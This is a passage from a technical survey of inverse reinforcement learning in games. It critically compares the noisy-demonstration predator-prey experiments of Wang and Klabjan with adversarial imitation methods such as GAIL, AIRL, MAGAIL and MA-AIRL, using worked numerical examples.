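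Later theory supports this design for small games. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that players who learn at the same rate may cycle, even in games with a single state. They prove that two players who each follow their own policy gradient approach an equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. The guarantee covers the slower player's policies on average over training, and it assumes policies are stored as tables and both players keep exploring at random.

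The separation their theorem requires is far larger than the one Wang and Klabjan use. For a target error of ε, the slower learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the faster one to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, leaving constants aside, the two differ by a factor of about 30,000. Wang and Klabjan's nine-to-one schedule and three-to-one learning rates give a combined factor of 27. The theorem doesn't guarantee that 27 is enough, but this doesn't show that it is too low, because a theorem's requirements are often much stricter than what is needed in practice.

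### Why the tabular objective has no local maxima

W(f) is the return of policy f against its best-responding opponent, averaged over all states. An equilibrium policy F maximises W. Gradient training could get stuck at a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. Wang and Klabjan prove that W has no such local maxima if the policy is a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every state.

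1. Some deterministic policy is always among the best responses to f, and there are finitely many deterministic policies. A small enough change to f can't turn a worse response into a best one, so only the current best responses matter.
2. If some shift in f's probabilities in one state raised its return against all of these responses at once, W would rise. At a local maximum, no state allows such a shift.
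3. A standard theorem on linear inequalities then implies that, in every state, the opponent can mix its current best responses so that no shift raises f's return against the mixture.
4. This makes f a best response to the mixture. The mixture is also a best response to f, because it uses only best responses. The two policies are therefore in equilibrium, and no other policy has a higher W.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why step 2 refers to all the best responses. Suppose f plays rock half the time, paper a sixth and scissors a third. Paper and rock are both best responses, and f loses an average of 1/6 per round to either. Moving some probability from rock to paper helps f against both, so f isn't at a local maximum. But an algorithm that has trained only the paper-playing opponent will move probability from rock to scissors, because that helps most against paper. Moving 0.05 from rock to scissors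 raises f's average loss against rock from about 0.17 to 0.22, so W falls.

Algorithm 2 trains one opponent at a time, so it can make this kind of move. Wang and Klabjan acknowledge that their analysis requires a gradient that accounts for every best response, and they suggest training several opponents as future work. With only one opponent, the algorithm depends on that opponent switching to the new best response before the policy has changed much.

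The proof does not extend to neural networks because it relies on changing the action probabilities in one state without changing those in the others. A network uses the same parameters for every state, so a change that improves play in one may worsen it in another. Training can then stop at a point where no small change to the parameters improves play, even though separate changes in each state would. The proof also assumes an exact best response, whereas the algorithm uses a trained approximation, and it does not address how long training takes.

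*Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) later analysed policy gradients quantitatively for these games when a parametrised function replaces the table. Neither that analysis nor Wang and Klabjan's proof covers the outer search for a reward. That search could still stop at a reward that is only locally optimal, even if every policy step found an exact equilibrium.

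## The three methods tested on one game at three noise levels

In 2018, Wang and Klabjan tested their own method against the Bayesian and decentralised methods on the same flawed recordings of a single game. Their method produced the best players at every noise level, by a wide margin. It is unclear how much of that margin comes from the noise, because the game was too large for either older method and Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild both to run them.

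### The chasing game

Two predators chase two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. In each turn, all four simultaneously move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where they are. A move always succeeds unless it would take the player off the grid, in which case the player stays put. Several players can share a square. The game has no captures and no end, so the chase continues after a predator reaches a prey.

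One side controls both predators and the other controls both prey, so each side has 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions per turn. The four positions give 25⁴ = 390,625 states, almost 500 times as many as the soccer game's 800.

The predators' reward is minus the distance between the farther prey and its nearest predator, and the prey's reward is plus that distance. If both predators stand on one prey while the other is six squares away, the predators get −6. The predators therefore do better by splitting up, and the prey do worse if they hide in the same corner. Wang and Klabjan adapted the game from an earlier cooperative one in which players gained by staying together. They reversed its reward and added a second player to each side.

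### Recordings with slips added

Wang and Klabjan trained near-equilibrium policies under the true reward, using the same adversarial training that their inference method uses. They then let these policies play each other and altered each player's action with a fixed probability. An altered move went 90 degrees to one side of the intended direction. If the player had meant to stay, it made one of the four moves at random.

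They recorded three sets of games, with alteration probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Each set contains 32,000 runs of ten steps, or 320,000 recorded states. Because each of the four players' actions can be altered independently, even a modest probability leaves many turns with at least one altered action.

| Chance that a player's action is altered | Turns with both predators acting as intended | Turns with all four players acting as intended |
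| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% |

Many of these slips do little harm, however, because distance on this grid is the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps. If a prey is above and to the right of a predator, moving up brings the predator as close as moving right. A predator that meant to go right is therefore no worse off for the moment if it slips upwards, but a downward slip takes it farther away. When the prey is straight ahead, a slip to either side takes the predator farther away. Two players placed at random on different squares are in different rows and columns two-thirds of the time, so about a third of slips from random positions would do no immediate harm.

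The recordings also contain fewer observations than the game has states. Even if the recorded states had been drawn uniformly at random, about 44% of all states would never appear, and most of the rest would appear only once or twice. An observer therefore can't identify a player's intended action by finding the most frequent one in each state, and has to generalise from similar states. All three methods used neural networks for this.

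### Rebuilding the Bayesian method

The original Bayesian method solves a quadratic program with one constraint for every state and every action of each side. For the chasing game, that makes 2 × 390,625 × 25 = 19,531,250 constraints on about 400,000 unknown rewards. The method also needs both experts' complete policies, which a recording this sparse can't supply.

Wang and Klabjan replaced the full set of constraints with random samples. At each training iteration they drew a recorded state and the experts' actions in it, picked alternative actions at random, and added a penalty if the recorded actions did worse than the alternatives. Solvers often adjust such penalties separately for each constraint, but that would have required another neural network, so they gave every constraint a fixed weight of 1.

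To avoid modelling the experts' policies, they also reversed the order of the calculation. The original program works from rewards to values, which means following the experts' policies arbitrarily far into the future. The rebuilt version learns a value V for each state first and then recovers the reward from single steps:

R(s) ≈ V(s) − 0.9 × V(next state).

The next state follows from the recorded actions and the known rules, so one recorded step is enough. Each of the two phases lasted 500,000 iterations. In both phases, Wang and Klabjan replaced the Gaussian prior with the regulariser they had designed for their own method, and they report that performance deteriorated drastically if they left the regulariser out of either phase. Once the reward was fixed, they used their own equilibrium algorithm to compute policies for it.

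With these changes, a single slip by a player adds a finite penalty, whereas in the original program it gave the true reward a likelihood of zero. In the two-square example with a 10% error rate, if the penalty equals the amount lost, the average penalty is 0.1 for the right order and 0.9 for the wrong one. The performance gap gives the same numbers, so in this simple case the rebuilt Bayesian method tolerates noise as well as Wang and Klabjan's own method.

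Recovering the reward from values can also magnify errors. Suppose the reward is 1 everywhere, so every state has a value of 10. The formula correctly gives 10 − 9 = 1. If the network overestimates the first state's value by 5%, the formula gives 10.5 − 9 = 1.5, a 50% error in the reward. The original program didn't have this weakness, because it solved for the rewards directly.

### Rebuilding the decentralised method

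Both steps of the decentralised method's loop are slow in a large game. Wang and Klabjan kept the loop but, when scoring rewards, compared the experts with one sampled pair of stored policies at each training iteration instead of with every stored pair. On average, this leaves the objective unchanged.

Computing an equilibrium from scratch in every round remained the main computational burden. The method was therefore limited to ten rounds, each with 50,000 iterations for the policies and another 50,000 for the reward. Even so, it took more than three times as long as either of the other methods.

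Ten rounds give the decentralised method at most ten pairs of policies to compare with the experts, and the first reward only has to favour the experts over a single pair. A reward can satisfy so few comparisons without being much like the true reward. Wang and Klabjan think the number of stored policies is probably critical to the method's success. Their own algorithm updated its reward at most 10,000 times, compared with 500,000 reward iterations in the decentralised method, but it kept adjusting its policies between batches of updates. The decentralised method kept its stored policies fixed for 50,000 iterations at a time.

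Stopping after ten rounds also makes the result depend on where the loop happened to be at that point. If the chasing game oscillates as the two-square example did, ten rounds are too few to average out the oscillation.

### The recovered rewards

The table shows the size of the correlation between each method's reward and the true reward, without its sign. Some of the correlations for the two older methods are probably negative, which would mean that their rewards tended to fall slightly as the true reward rose.

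| Method | 5% altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Klabjan | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian, rebuilt | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Decentralised, rebuilt | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

(For 10% noise, Wang and Klabjan give 0.65 when they discuss their method alone and 0.68 in the comparison.)

Noise makes no visible difference to the first row, and the gap between that row and the others is large. But a correlation of about 0.66 is less impressive than it looks, because the regulariser alone would produce one at least as high. It favours rewards that fall linearly as the average of the four predator–prey distances grows. Across all 390,625 states, that average has a correlation of about 0.74 with the distance that sets the true reward. The regulariser's preferred reward, used without any demonstrations, would therefore have scored slightly higher on this measure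 than Wang and Klabjan's method did at any noise level.

This is only a rough guide, because the correlation would be different on another sample of states, such as the positions that arise in good play, where the distances vary less. Still, it means that the first row of the table can't show that the demonstrations taught the method anything about the reward. The change in the players' strategies between iteration 20,000 and the end of training is better evidence of that.

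Both older methods trained with the same regulariser at the same weight but ended far below 0.74, so their objectives must have moved the reward away from a fairly good guess. Wang and Klabjan's objective left that guess roughly as good on this measure and improved the resulting play.

### The recovered policies

Wang and Klabjan then played each method's policies in the original game against near-equilibrium opponents. They measured how much worse each side did than an equilibrium player would have done in its place.

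| Side and method | 5% altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predators, Wang and Klabjan | 11.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Predators, Bayesian | 24.1% | 44.3% | 68.5% |
| Predators, decentralised | 197.0% | 100.0% | 200.1% |
| Prey, Wang and Klabjan | 4.4% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Prey, Bayesian | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| Prey, decentralised | 38.9% | 41.9% | 40.9% |

The reward is a distance, so the percentage losses can be read as changes in distance. If they are shares of the equilibrium value, predators that lose 10% are 10% farther from the farther prey than equilibrium predators would be, averaged over the discounted game. Predators that lose 200% are three times as far away. When the prey lose a third, the predators are a third closer. The prey's loss can't exceed 100%, because a distance can't be negative, but the predators' loss can, so the two halves of the table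 aren't on the same scale.

Wang and Klabjan's method has the smallest loss in all six comparisons, and the Bayesian method beats the decentralised one in all six. Such a consistent ordering, with such large differences, is unlikely to be an accident of training. The individual numbers are less reliable. The decentralised predators lost 197% with the cleanest data, half as much with noisier data and 200% with the noisiest. More errors in the data shouldn't help, so the swing suggests luck in the training run or in the round at which the loop stopped.

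The error bars that Wang and Klabjan report for their own method come from batches of 64 sampled states or 64 rounds of play, so they show how much results vary from game to game with one trained set of networks. They don't show how much results vary between training runs, and Wang and Klabjan report no repeated runs at any noise level. The three noise levels are a weak substitute, because the method was trained separately on each and lost between 10% and 13% with the predators every time.

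In the abstract of the published version, Wang and Klabjan claim that the method recovers rewards and policies regardless of the quality of the demonstrations. The predators' results support this up to 20% noise, but the prey's loss more than doubled over the same range, from 4.4% to 9.3%. That increase is small in absolute terms, and without repeated runs it could be due to chance, but the loss rose with each increase in noise, as one would expect.

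Only the Bayesian predators decline steeply as noise increases. The Bayesian prey lost about a third at every noise level. A single reward function produced both policies, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

All these scores come from games against near-equilibrium opponents, so, like the performance gap, they don't measure exploitability. That would require training a new opponent against each recovered policy under the true reward. Wang and Klabjan ran this kind of check during training, but under the inferred reward.

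### Why noise shrinks the reward but not the skill

Wang and Klabjan's recovered rewards had a narrower range between the best and worst states when players slipped more often. The correlation and the quality of play stayed about the same.

The objective explains this fairly well, because it minimises the experts' shortfall, which is proportional to the size of the rewards. Suppose each altered move loses 1 unit of reward. With 5% of moves altered, the average shortfall is 0.05 per move, and with 20% it is 0.2. Dividing all rewards by four would bring the second figure back to 0.05. The variance term in the regulariser limits this shrinking by pulling the rewards towards a fixed spread. Training balances the two effects, and noisier data lead to smaller rewards.

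The data may also contribute, because the regulariser measures the spread of rewards over recorded states. Noisier games probably scatter the players over more varied positions. If the distances vary more, a reward can change less per unit of distance and still reach the same overall spread. Wang and Klabjan did not separate these two effects.

Neither effect changes the best play, because rescaling a reward doesn't change how policies rank. The scale does matter if someone combines the inferred reward with something else. Suppose an engineer adds a fuel penalty of 0.5 per move to a robot predator. If the recovered reward for getting one square closer is 1, the robot will move. If noisier recordings have shrunk that reward to 0.4, a single step loses more than it gains in that turn, and the robot may stay where it is even though its demonstrators wanted the prey just as much. The same problem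 affects comparisons between demonstrators, because a careless group and a careful one with identical goals would appear to care about them to different degrees. The softmax observer in the two-square example made a similar mistake.

### Runs that would have isolated the noise

The most useful missing result is a run on clean recordings. Both older methods assume that the demonstrators play optimally, so they were built for unaltered equilibrium play. If the rebuilt Bayesian method had done well on that data and lost 24% at the lowest noise level, the slips would be the cause. If it had also done badly on clean data, the cause would be the sampled constraints, the fixed penalty or the two-phase calculation. Wang and Klabjan's results start at 5% noise, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

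The same gap affects their own method. Its predators lose about 12% when one action in twenty is altered, and quadrupling the noise adds only 1.5 percentage points to that loss. Most of the loss is therefore probably unrelated to noise, and could come from the mismatch between the inferred and true rewards or from imperfect training of the policies. A run with no altered actions would show how much loss occurs without noise.

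Wang and Klabjan blame the Bayesian method's results on its need for accurate models of the experts' policies and on its strict requirement that every expert action be optimal. Those are good criticisms of the original program, but they fit the version in this experiment less well, because it used no model of the experts' policies and replaced the strict requirement with a penalty. The amplified errors in the value function are at least as plausible a cause.

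Tuning is another possible cause. Wang and Klabjan fix the penalty weight at 1 because one can adjust the weight of the regulariser instead. They then set that weight to 0.25 to match their own method, so the balance between the two terms came from settings that suited a different algorithm. In a separate experiment with a known reward, they compared their equilibrium solver with an older one and used a grid search to find the older solver's best penalty weight. A similar search here would have made the comparison fairer, though the differences are large enough that it might not have changed the ranking.

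A player trained by plain imitation would also have been a demanding opponent. The demonstrators, which are themselves networks, act as an equilibrium player would at least 80% of the time, and their errors have no consistent direction. A network trained to predict their moves, with its less likely predictions discarded, might filter out most of the errors without inferring any reward. It might not win, because it would also lose some of the deliberate randomness of equilibrium play. Neither comparison table includes such a player or the score of the noisy demonstrators, so it is unclear whether the recovered policies play better than the networks they learned from.

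The noise suits Wang and Klabjan's assumption that experts play reasonably well. A consistent misjudgement would be a harder test. If both predators always chased the nearer prey, for example, the reward with the smallest shortfall might be one that depends only on the nearer prey, because these predators play well under it. The experiment doesn't test how the method would respond to such a misjudgement.

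The regulariser further limits what the test can show. It gave all three methods the same assumption, that predators want to be close to prey. That is most of what there is to know about this game. The methods may not have benefited equally, because Wang and Klabjan's method starts from the assumption and gradually corrects it, which works well when the assumption is nearly right. In a game whose rules the observer understood less well, the starting point would be worse, and the ranking could be different.

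No other group appears to have rerun the experiment or compared the same three methods since. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports rewards that correlate strongly with the true ones and better imitation than earlier methods, but on different tasks. The evidence for preferring Wang and Klabjan's method on noisy play therefore still comes from one game, one kind of error and one trained model per setting.

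## Adversarial inference with a discriminator

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and related methods, a learner imitates the demonstrators, including their mistakes, so that a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from theirs. The methods differ in whether they also produce a reward and, if they do, in how they handle the mistakes.

### How GAIL copies a demonstrator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that inverse reinforcement learning is unnecessarily indirect when the goal is only to imitate. Many of its algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, and the reward they produce must still be turned into a policy. They therefore worked out which policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it, and looked for a way to learn that policy directly.

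Ho and Ermon's analysis uses a policy's occupancy measure, which gives, for every state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The occupancy measure determines the policy, because dividing the count for an action by the total for its state gives the action's probability. Ho and Ermon prove that if a learner applies maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then trains a policy on the resulting reward with the same bonus for randomness, that policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure and is therefore the demonstrator's own policy. If the demonstrator in the two-square example errs 10% of the time, so does the learner.

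Restricting the reward can change this. Older apprenticeship learning algorithms seek a policy that compares well with the expert under every cost function in a limited set. Suppose costs may depend only on p, the share of choices that go to the worse square. If the set contains costs of either sign, the learner's worst-case shortfall against the expert is |p − 0.1|, which is smallest when p matches the expert's 0.1. If the observer knows that choosing this square can only be bad, the worst case is p − 0.1, and the best policy never chooses it. The learner then outperforms the expert, but only because the observer already knew which square was worse. Ho and Ermon warn that doing well on the chosen set doesn't guarantee good imitation if the true cost lies outside it.

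Exact matching is also impractical with a finite recording. In a large environment most actions never appear in the data, and a policy that matched the data exactly could never take them. GAIL instead penalises differences between the two occupancy measures, and a classifier supplies the penalty. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a move came from the demonstrations. Training raises the average of log D on demonstrated moves plus the average of log(1 − D) on the learner's moves.
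3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher where D is higher.

For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs the demonstrator's occupancy divided by the sum of the demonstrator's occupancy and the learner's. If the demonstrator takes the better square 90% of the time, the outputs are as follows.

| Learner's share of better choices | D, better square | D, worse square | Training favours |
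| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | The better square |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 | The worse square |

The last row shows the problem with noisy demonstrations. If the learner becomes more accurate than the demonstrator, the discriminator can distinguish the two because the learner makes fewer mistakes. The next policy step then adds mistakes until their error rates match.

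GAIL has an advantage over behavioural cloning, which fits the demonstrated actions one step at a time. A cloned policy that drifts off course reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, where its errors grow. A GAIL policy is trained in the environment and learns to stay near the demonstrated states. This helps protect it from its own errors, but it can still copy the demonstrator's.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, D equals 0.5 for every move, so the finished discriminator contains no information about the reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore classify GAIL as imitation and list inverse reinforcement learning separately.

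### Reading a reward from the discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the same contest but changes the form of the classifier so that a reward survives it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. The algorithm knows that probability and fills it in, so only f has to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, this simplifies to

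f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The first term is the candidate reward. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it acts as a bonus for randomness. Each round collects new runs, retrains the discriminator, recomputes this reward and updates the policy. An earlier version by Finn and colleagues classified whole runs instead of single moves. Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly, because estimates based on whole runs vary too much.

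At the optimum the learner matches the demonstrator and D is again 0.5 everywhere. But D can only be 0.5 if exp(f) equals π, so

f(s, a) = log π(a | s) = log (the demonstrator's probability of taking a in s).

The discriminator no longer distinguishes anything, but f still differs between the squares. For the two-square demonstrator with a 10% error rate, f is ln 0.9, or −0.11, for the better square and ln 0.1, or −2.30, for the worse one. The difference of 2.2 is the same estimate an observer gets by assuming softmax choices at a temperature of 1. If the demonstrator errs 60% of the time, the difference is −0.4, and f is higher for the worse square.

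AIRL thus uses the frequency of a mistake to set the size of its reward. Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy is optimal when the bonus for randomness is included, so the assumed demonstrator makes softmax errors. If the real demonstrator does too, f is the advantage of each action, which is its value minus the average value of acting in that state, with the bonus counted in both values. For an epsilon-greedy demonstrator, f still equals the log-probabilities, but they don't measure how much value a mistake loses.

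How much harm this causes depends on what the user does with f afterwards. A learner trained on f with the randomness bonus errs 10% of the time, like the demonstrator. Without the bonus, it always picks the better square, so it avoids the demonstrator's errors as long as they are in the minority. GAIL doesn't give users this choice, because it leaves them no reward to optimise.

Dropping the bonus can cause a different error over longer runs. Suppose a demonstrator takes route A 60% of the time and route B 40% of the time. Route A has ten further steps, and the demonstrator slips 10% of the time on each, while route B has none. Without discounting, the best total on route A is ln 0.6 + 10 × ln 0.9, about −1.56, and the total on route B is ln 0.4, about −0.92. A learner that maximises f takes route B, although the demonstrator preferred A, because each step where the demonstrator sometimes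 slipped slightly lowers route A's total.

### Removing shaping does not remove mistakes

A reward made of log-probabilities also transfers badly, since it scores each action by what the demonstrator did in the original environment. Fu and colleagues report cases in which it merely encourages mimicry and fails after the environment changes. Their remedy splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

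where s′ is the next state. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that reflects planning and leave g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The proof requires the states to be sufficiently interconnected and the demonstrations to be optimal in the sense just described. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states that a state-only reward can be identified up to a constant.

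Fu and colleagues report that AIRL can recover the exact reward in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. On continuous control tasks, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL in the original environment and did much better than GAIL when the environment changed. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, so these results concern transfer rather than tolerance of mistakes.

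The split leaves mistakes in the reward, as a small example shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player starts on a neutral square, steps to one of two others, and must then step back. The two first steps share g(start) and h(start), so the difference between their log-probabilities, 2.2, must equal 0.9 × [h(better) − h(worse)]. The difference in h is therefore about 2.4. The forced step back has probability 1, so its log-probability is 0, and g must differ between the two squares by the same 2.4.

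The true difference is 1. A softmax demonstrator with a temperature of 1 would choose wrongly 29% of the time here, and the same calculation would give exactly 1. The epsilon-greedy demonstrator erred less often, so the inferred difference of 2.4 is too large. The inferred difference would still be 2.4 if the squares were worth 10 and 0. Restricting the reward to states removes ambiguity about shaping, but it does not correct for the demonstrator's error rate.

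### One discriminator per player

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL to games. Its method, MAGAIL, trains a policy for each player and, in its general form, gives each player a discriminator that compares the player's moves with the corresponding expert's. The discriminators still influence one another, because each policy trains in an environment that contains the other policies.

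MAGAIL's theory assumes that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium in which each expert's policy is the only best response to the others. Ideally, each player's learner would train alongside the other players' experts. Because the experts aren't available during training, MAGAIL has the learners play one another and matches their joint behaviour to the recordings.

An observer who knows how the players' rewards are related can use one of two other versions. The centralised version assumes that all players share a reward, so one discriminator can judge them jointly. The zero-sum version relies on an inequality much like the one behind Wang and Klabjan's performance gap. If E₁ and E₂ are the two experts and π₁ and π₂ the learners, then

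v(E₁, π₂) ≥ v(E₁, E₂) ≥ v(π₁, E₂).

The discriminator is meant to give higher rewards to games between the first expert and the second learner than to games between the first learner and the second expert. Wang and Klabjan replace the experts in this inequality with computed equilibrium policies, which matters when the experts make mistakes. If the second expert in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a first learner who plays paper wins every round, and the discriminator would have to give those wins low rewards to satisfy the inequality.

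Song and colleagues compared the three versions with two baselines: behavioural cloning, and GAIL applied to one player at a time while cloned policies controlled the others. They used simulated tasks in which simple agents move around a plane with landmarks, and 100 to 400 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one cooperative task, a speaker who knows the target but can't move has to guide a listener to it. Centralised MAGAIL reached expert performance with 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning was still far below it with 400.

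Two tasks were competitive. In predator-prey, three slow pursuers chase a faster agent around obstacles. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target that its adversary can't identify directly. Song and colleagues had each trained policy play against a cloned opponent. All the figures are the agent's reward, so lower numbers are better for the adversary.

| Method | Predator-prey, as agent | Predator-prey, as pursuers | Keep-away, as agent | Keep-away, as adversary |
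| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | −93.20 | −93.20 | 24.22 | 24.22 |
| GAIL, one player at a time | −90.55 | −93.71 | 26.22 | 24.04 |
| MAGAIL, centralised | −91.36 | −93.75 | 26.61 | 23.28 |
| MAGAIL, one discriminator each | −85.00 | −95.22 | 28.73 | 23.56 |
| MAGAIL, zero-sum | −89.4 | −95.48 | 27.80 | 23.19 |

Separate discriminators produced the best agents in both tasks, and the zero-sum version produced the best adversaries. The centralised version assumes a shared reward, which is false here, and it never came first. But these policies were tested against cloned opponents, the weakest in the comparison, and beating those doesn't show that a policy would do well against an opponent trained to exploit it.

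In another test, which used imperfect demonstrations, several two-legged walkers had to carry a long plank together. The experts had learned to carry heavy weights over level ground, but the learners had lighter weights and bumps in the way, so copying the experts meant using too much force. With ten demonstrations, walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time and earned a reward of 1.26, while centralised MAGAIL failed 26.2% of the time and earned 26.57. MAGAIL may have done better because it practises in the new environment. The test doesn't show how it copes with demonstrators who make mistakes, because these experts had performed well in the conditions they trained in. Song and colleagues also tested only one degree of mismatch between the experts' conditions and the learners'.

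### Players who respond noisily to one another

Like GAIL, MAGAIL does not recover a reward. MA-AIRL, the method in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recovers one by giving each player an AIRL-style discriminator. MA-AIRL also replaces Nash equilibrium, under which players never choose a worse action, with an equilibrium that allows for errors.

In a game with a single move, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium is the share of time that the players would spend on each combination of actions if they revised their choices in turn forever. On player i's turn, the others' actions stay fixed, and i picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × i's reward). At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. For longer games, the calculation starts with the last step and works backwards, replacing the immediate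 reward with the value of the rest of the game.

In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, each player responds to the others' probabilities rather than to their actual moves. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. With λ = 1, the revising players match 73% of the time, because each responds to the other's current move. In the quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses left half the time, independently of the other, so they match only 50% of the time. An observer who assumes the wrong model will misjudge how much the players value coordination.

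Computing the probability of a complete recording under this equilibrium is intractable. MA-AIRL maximises a pseudolikelihood instead, multiplying together each player's probability of acting as it did given the others' actions. With enough data from such an equilibrium, this leads to the same rewards. The discriminator for player i is

exp(fᵢ(s, all actions)) / [exp(fᵢ(s, all actions)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)],

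where qᵢ is the learned policy. Each qᵢ depends only on the state, so the learned players choose independently once they see it. They couldn't reproduce the example's 73% rate while also choosing left and right equally often, unless something in the state told them which side to choose.

The derivation sets λ to 1, which loses no generality because scaling a player's rewards has the same effect as changing λ. The equilibrium therefore covers demonstrators who make softmax errors at any fixed temperature, but leaves the rewards' absolute scale unknown. It doesn't cover slips whose frequency is unrelated to their consequences, consistent misjudgements, or players who prepared for stronger opponents than the ones they met. It also doesn't let a player's temperature vary between states, such as when someone plays carelessly in positions they find boring. The discriminators will still fit such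 behaviour, but by changing the rewards. Dec-AIRL, the human–robot method, also takes its rewards from a discriminator and has the same weakness.

### What the MA-AIRL experiments measured

The experiments used the speaker–listener task, a version of keep-away, and a navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks. The researchers trained experts on the true rewards, recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps, and compared MA-AIRL with MAGAIL. Both methods started from cloned policies, and neither was given information about which agents were cooperating.

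| Measure | Expert | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, return | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 |
| Speaker–listener, return | −12.71 | −12.81 | −12.73 |
| Keep-away, agent's return when the learner is the agent | −6.80 | −6.98 | −6.79 |
| Keep-away, agent's return when the learner is the adversary | −6.80 | −6.92 | −7.37 |
| Navigation, correlation with true reward | – | 0.556 | 0.882 |
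| Speaker–listener, correlation with true reward | – | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away, average correlation with true reward | – | 0.445 | 0.694 |

MA-AIRL has the better figure in every row, but the differences in play are mostly small. In navigation, on a scale from random play (−391.3) to expert play, MAGAIL reached 97% and MA-AIRL 99%. In the speaker–listener task, the two methods differ by 0.08, but results varied by about 1.6 between training runs. In keep-away, results varied by about 0.3 between runs, and only the difference for the adversary is larger than that.

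The correlations, and how they changed during training, distinguish the methods more clearly. In navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high, while the correlation for MAGAIL's reward signal began high and then fell sharply, as one would expect of a discriminator whose output approaches 0.5 everywhere. Both methods had their lowest correlations in the competitive game. MA-AIRL's 0.694 there can't be compared with the roughly 0.66 that Wang and Klabjan obtained, because the games differ and MA-AIRL's correlations compare totals over whole runs rather than rewards in individual states.

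These experiments never varied the quality of the demonstrations, so they didn't test a main argument for the new equilibrium, which was that methods based on Nash equilibrium might not cope with irrational experts. MA-AIRL's lead over MAGAIL could come from the form of its discriminator alone. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism experiments, an adapted version of MA-AIRL did worse than random guessing, even though the demonstrators made softmax errors. That was a different inference problem, so the result is only weak evidence about the original method, but it suggests that a suitable error model isn't enough by itself.

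### Weighting and relabelling the demonstrations

Researchers working on single-agent imitation have studied noisy demonstrations more directly. For example, *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu et al., 2019) guides the discriminator with confidence scores, which estimate how likely each recorded move is to have come from an optimal policy. Only some of the moves need scores. In one of the paper's two methods, a classifier learns from the scored moves and predicts scores for the rest, and GAIL then weights each move according to its score.

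Suppose a demonstrator makes mistakes in 10% of its moves, and annotators score correct moves 0.95 and mistakes 0.3. Weighting the moves by these scores reduces the share of mistakes to 0.03 out of 0.885, or about 3.4%. A learner that matches the weighted data makes mistakes at this lower rate, so accurate scores can make it better than its demonstrator.

The same weights don't correct an AIRL-style reward. In the two-square example, they would raise the difference between the squares from 2.2 to about 3.4, farther from the true value of 1. With cleaner data, the observer can rank the rewards more reliably but still can't infer how much they differ. If the annotators share the demonstrators' misjudgements, their scores would reinforce the errors.

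Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, object that data with reliable confidence labels are usually hard to collect. Some methods instead estimate the demonstrations' confidence scores during training. One of these, Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning, extends AIRL to learn the scores and a policy together (cited by Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*).

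Tangkaratt and colleagues, in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, dispense with confidence labels by changing the discriminator's loss function. They use a symmetric loss, for which the loss from calling a move good and the loss from calling it bad always add up to the same constant, c. Suppose a share η of the training labels is wrong at random. A classifier with an average loss of L on correct labels then has an average loss of

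(1 − η)L + η(c − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηc

on the faulty ones. As long as η is below one half, the classifier with the lowest loss on the faulty labels also has the lowest loss on the correct ones. The usual logarithmic loss lacks this property. It grows without limit as a classifier becomes confidently wrong, so a few mislabelled moves can have a large influence.

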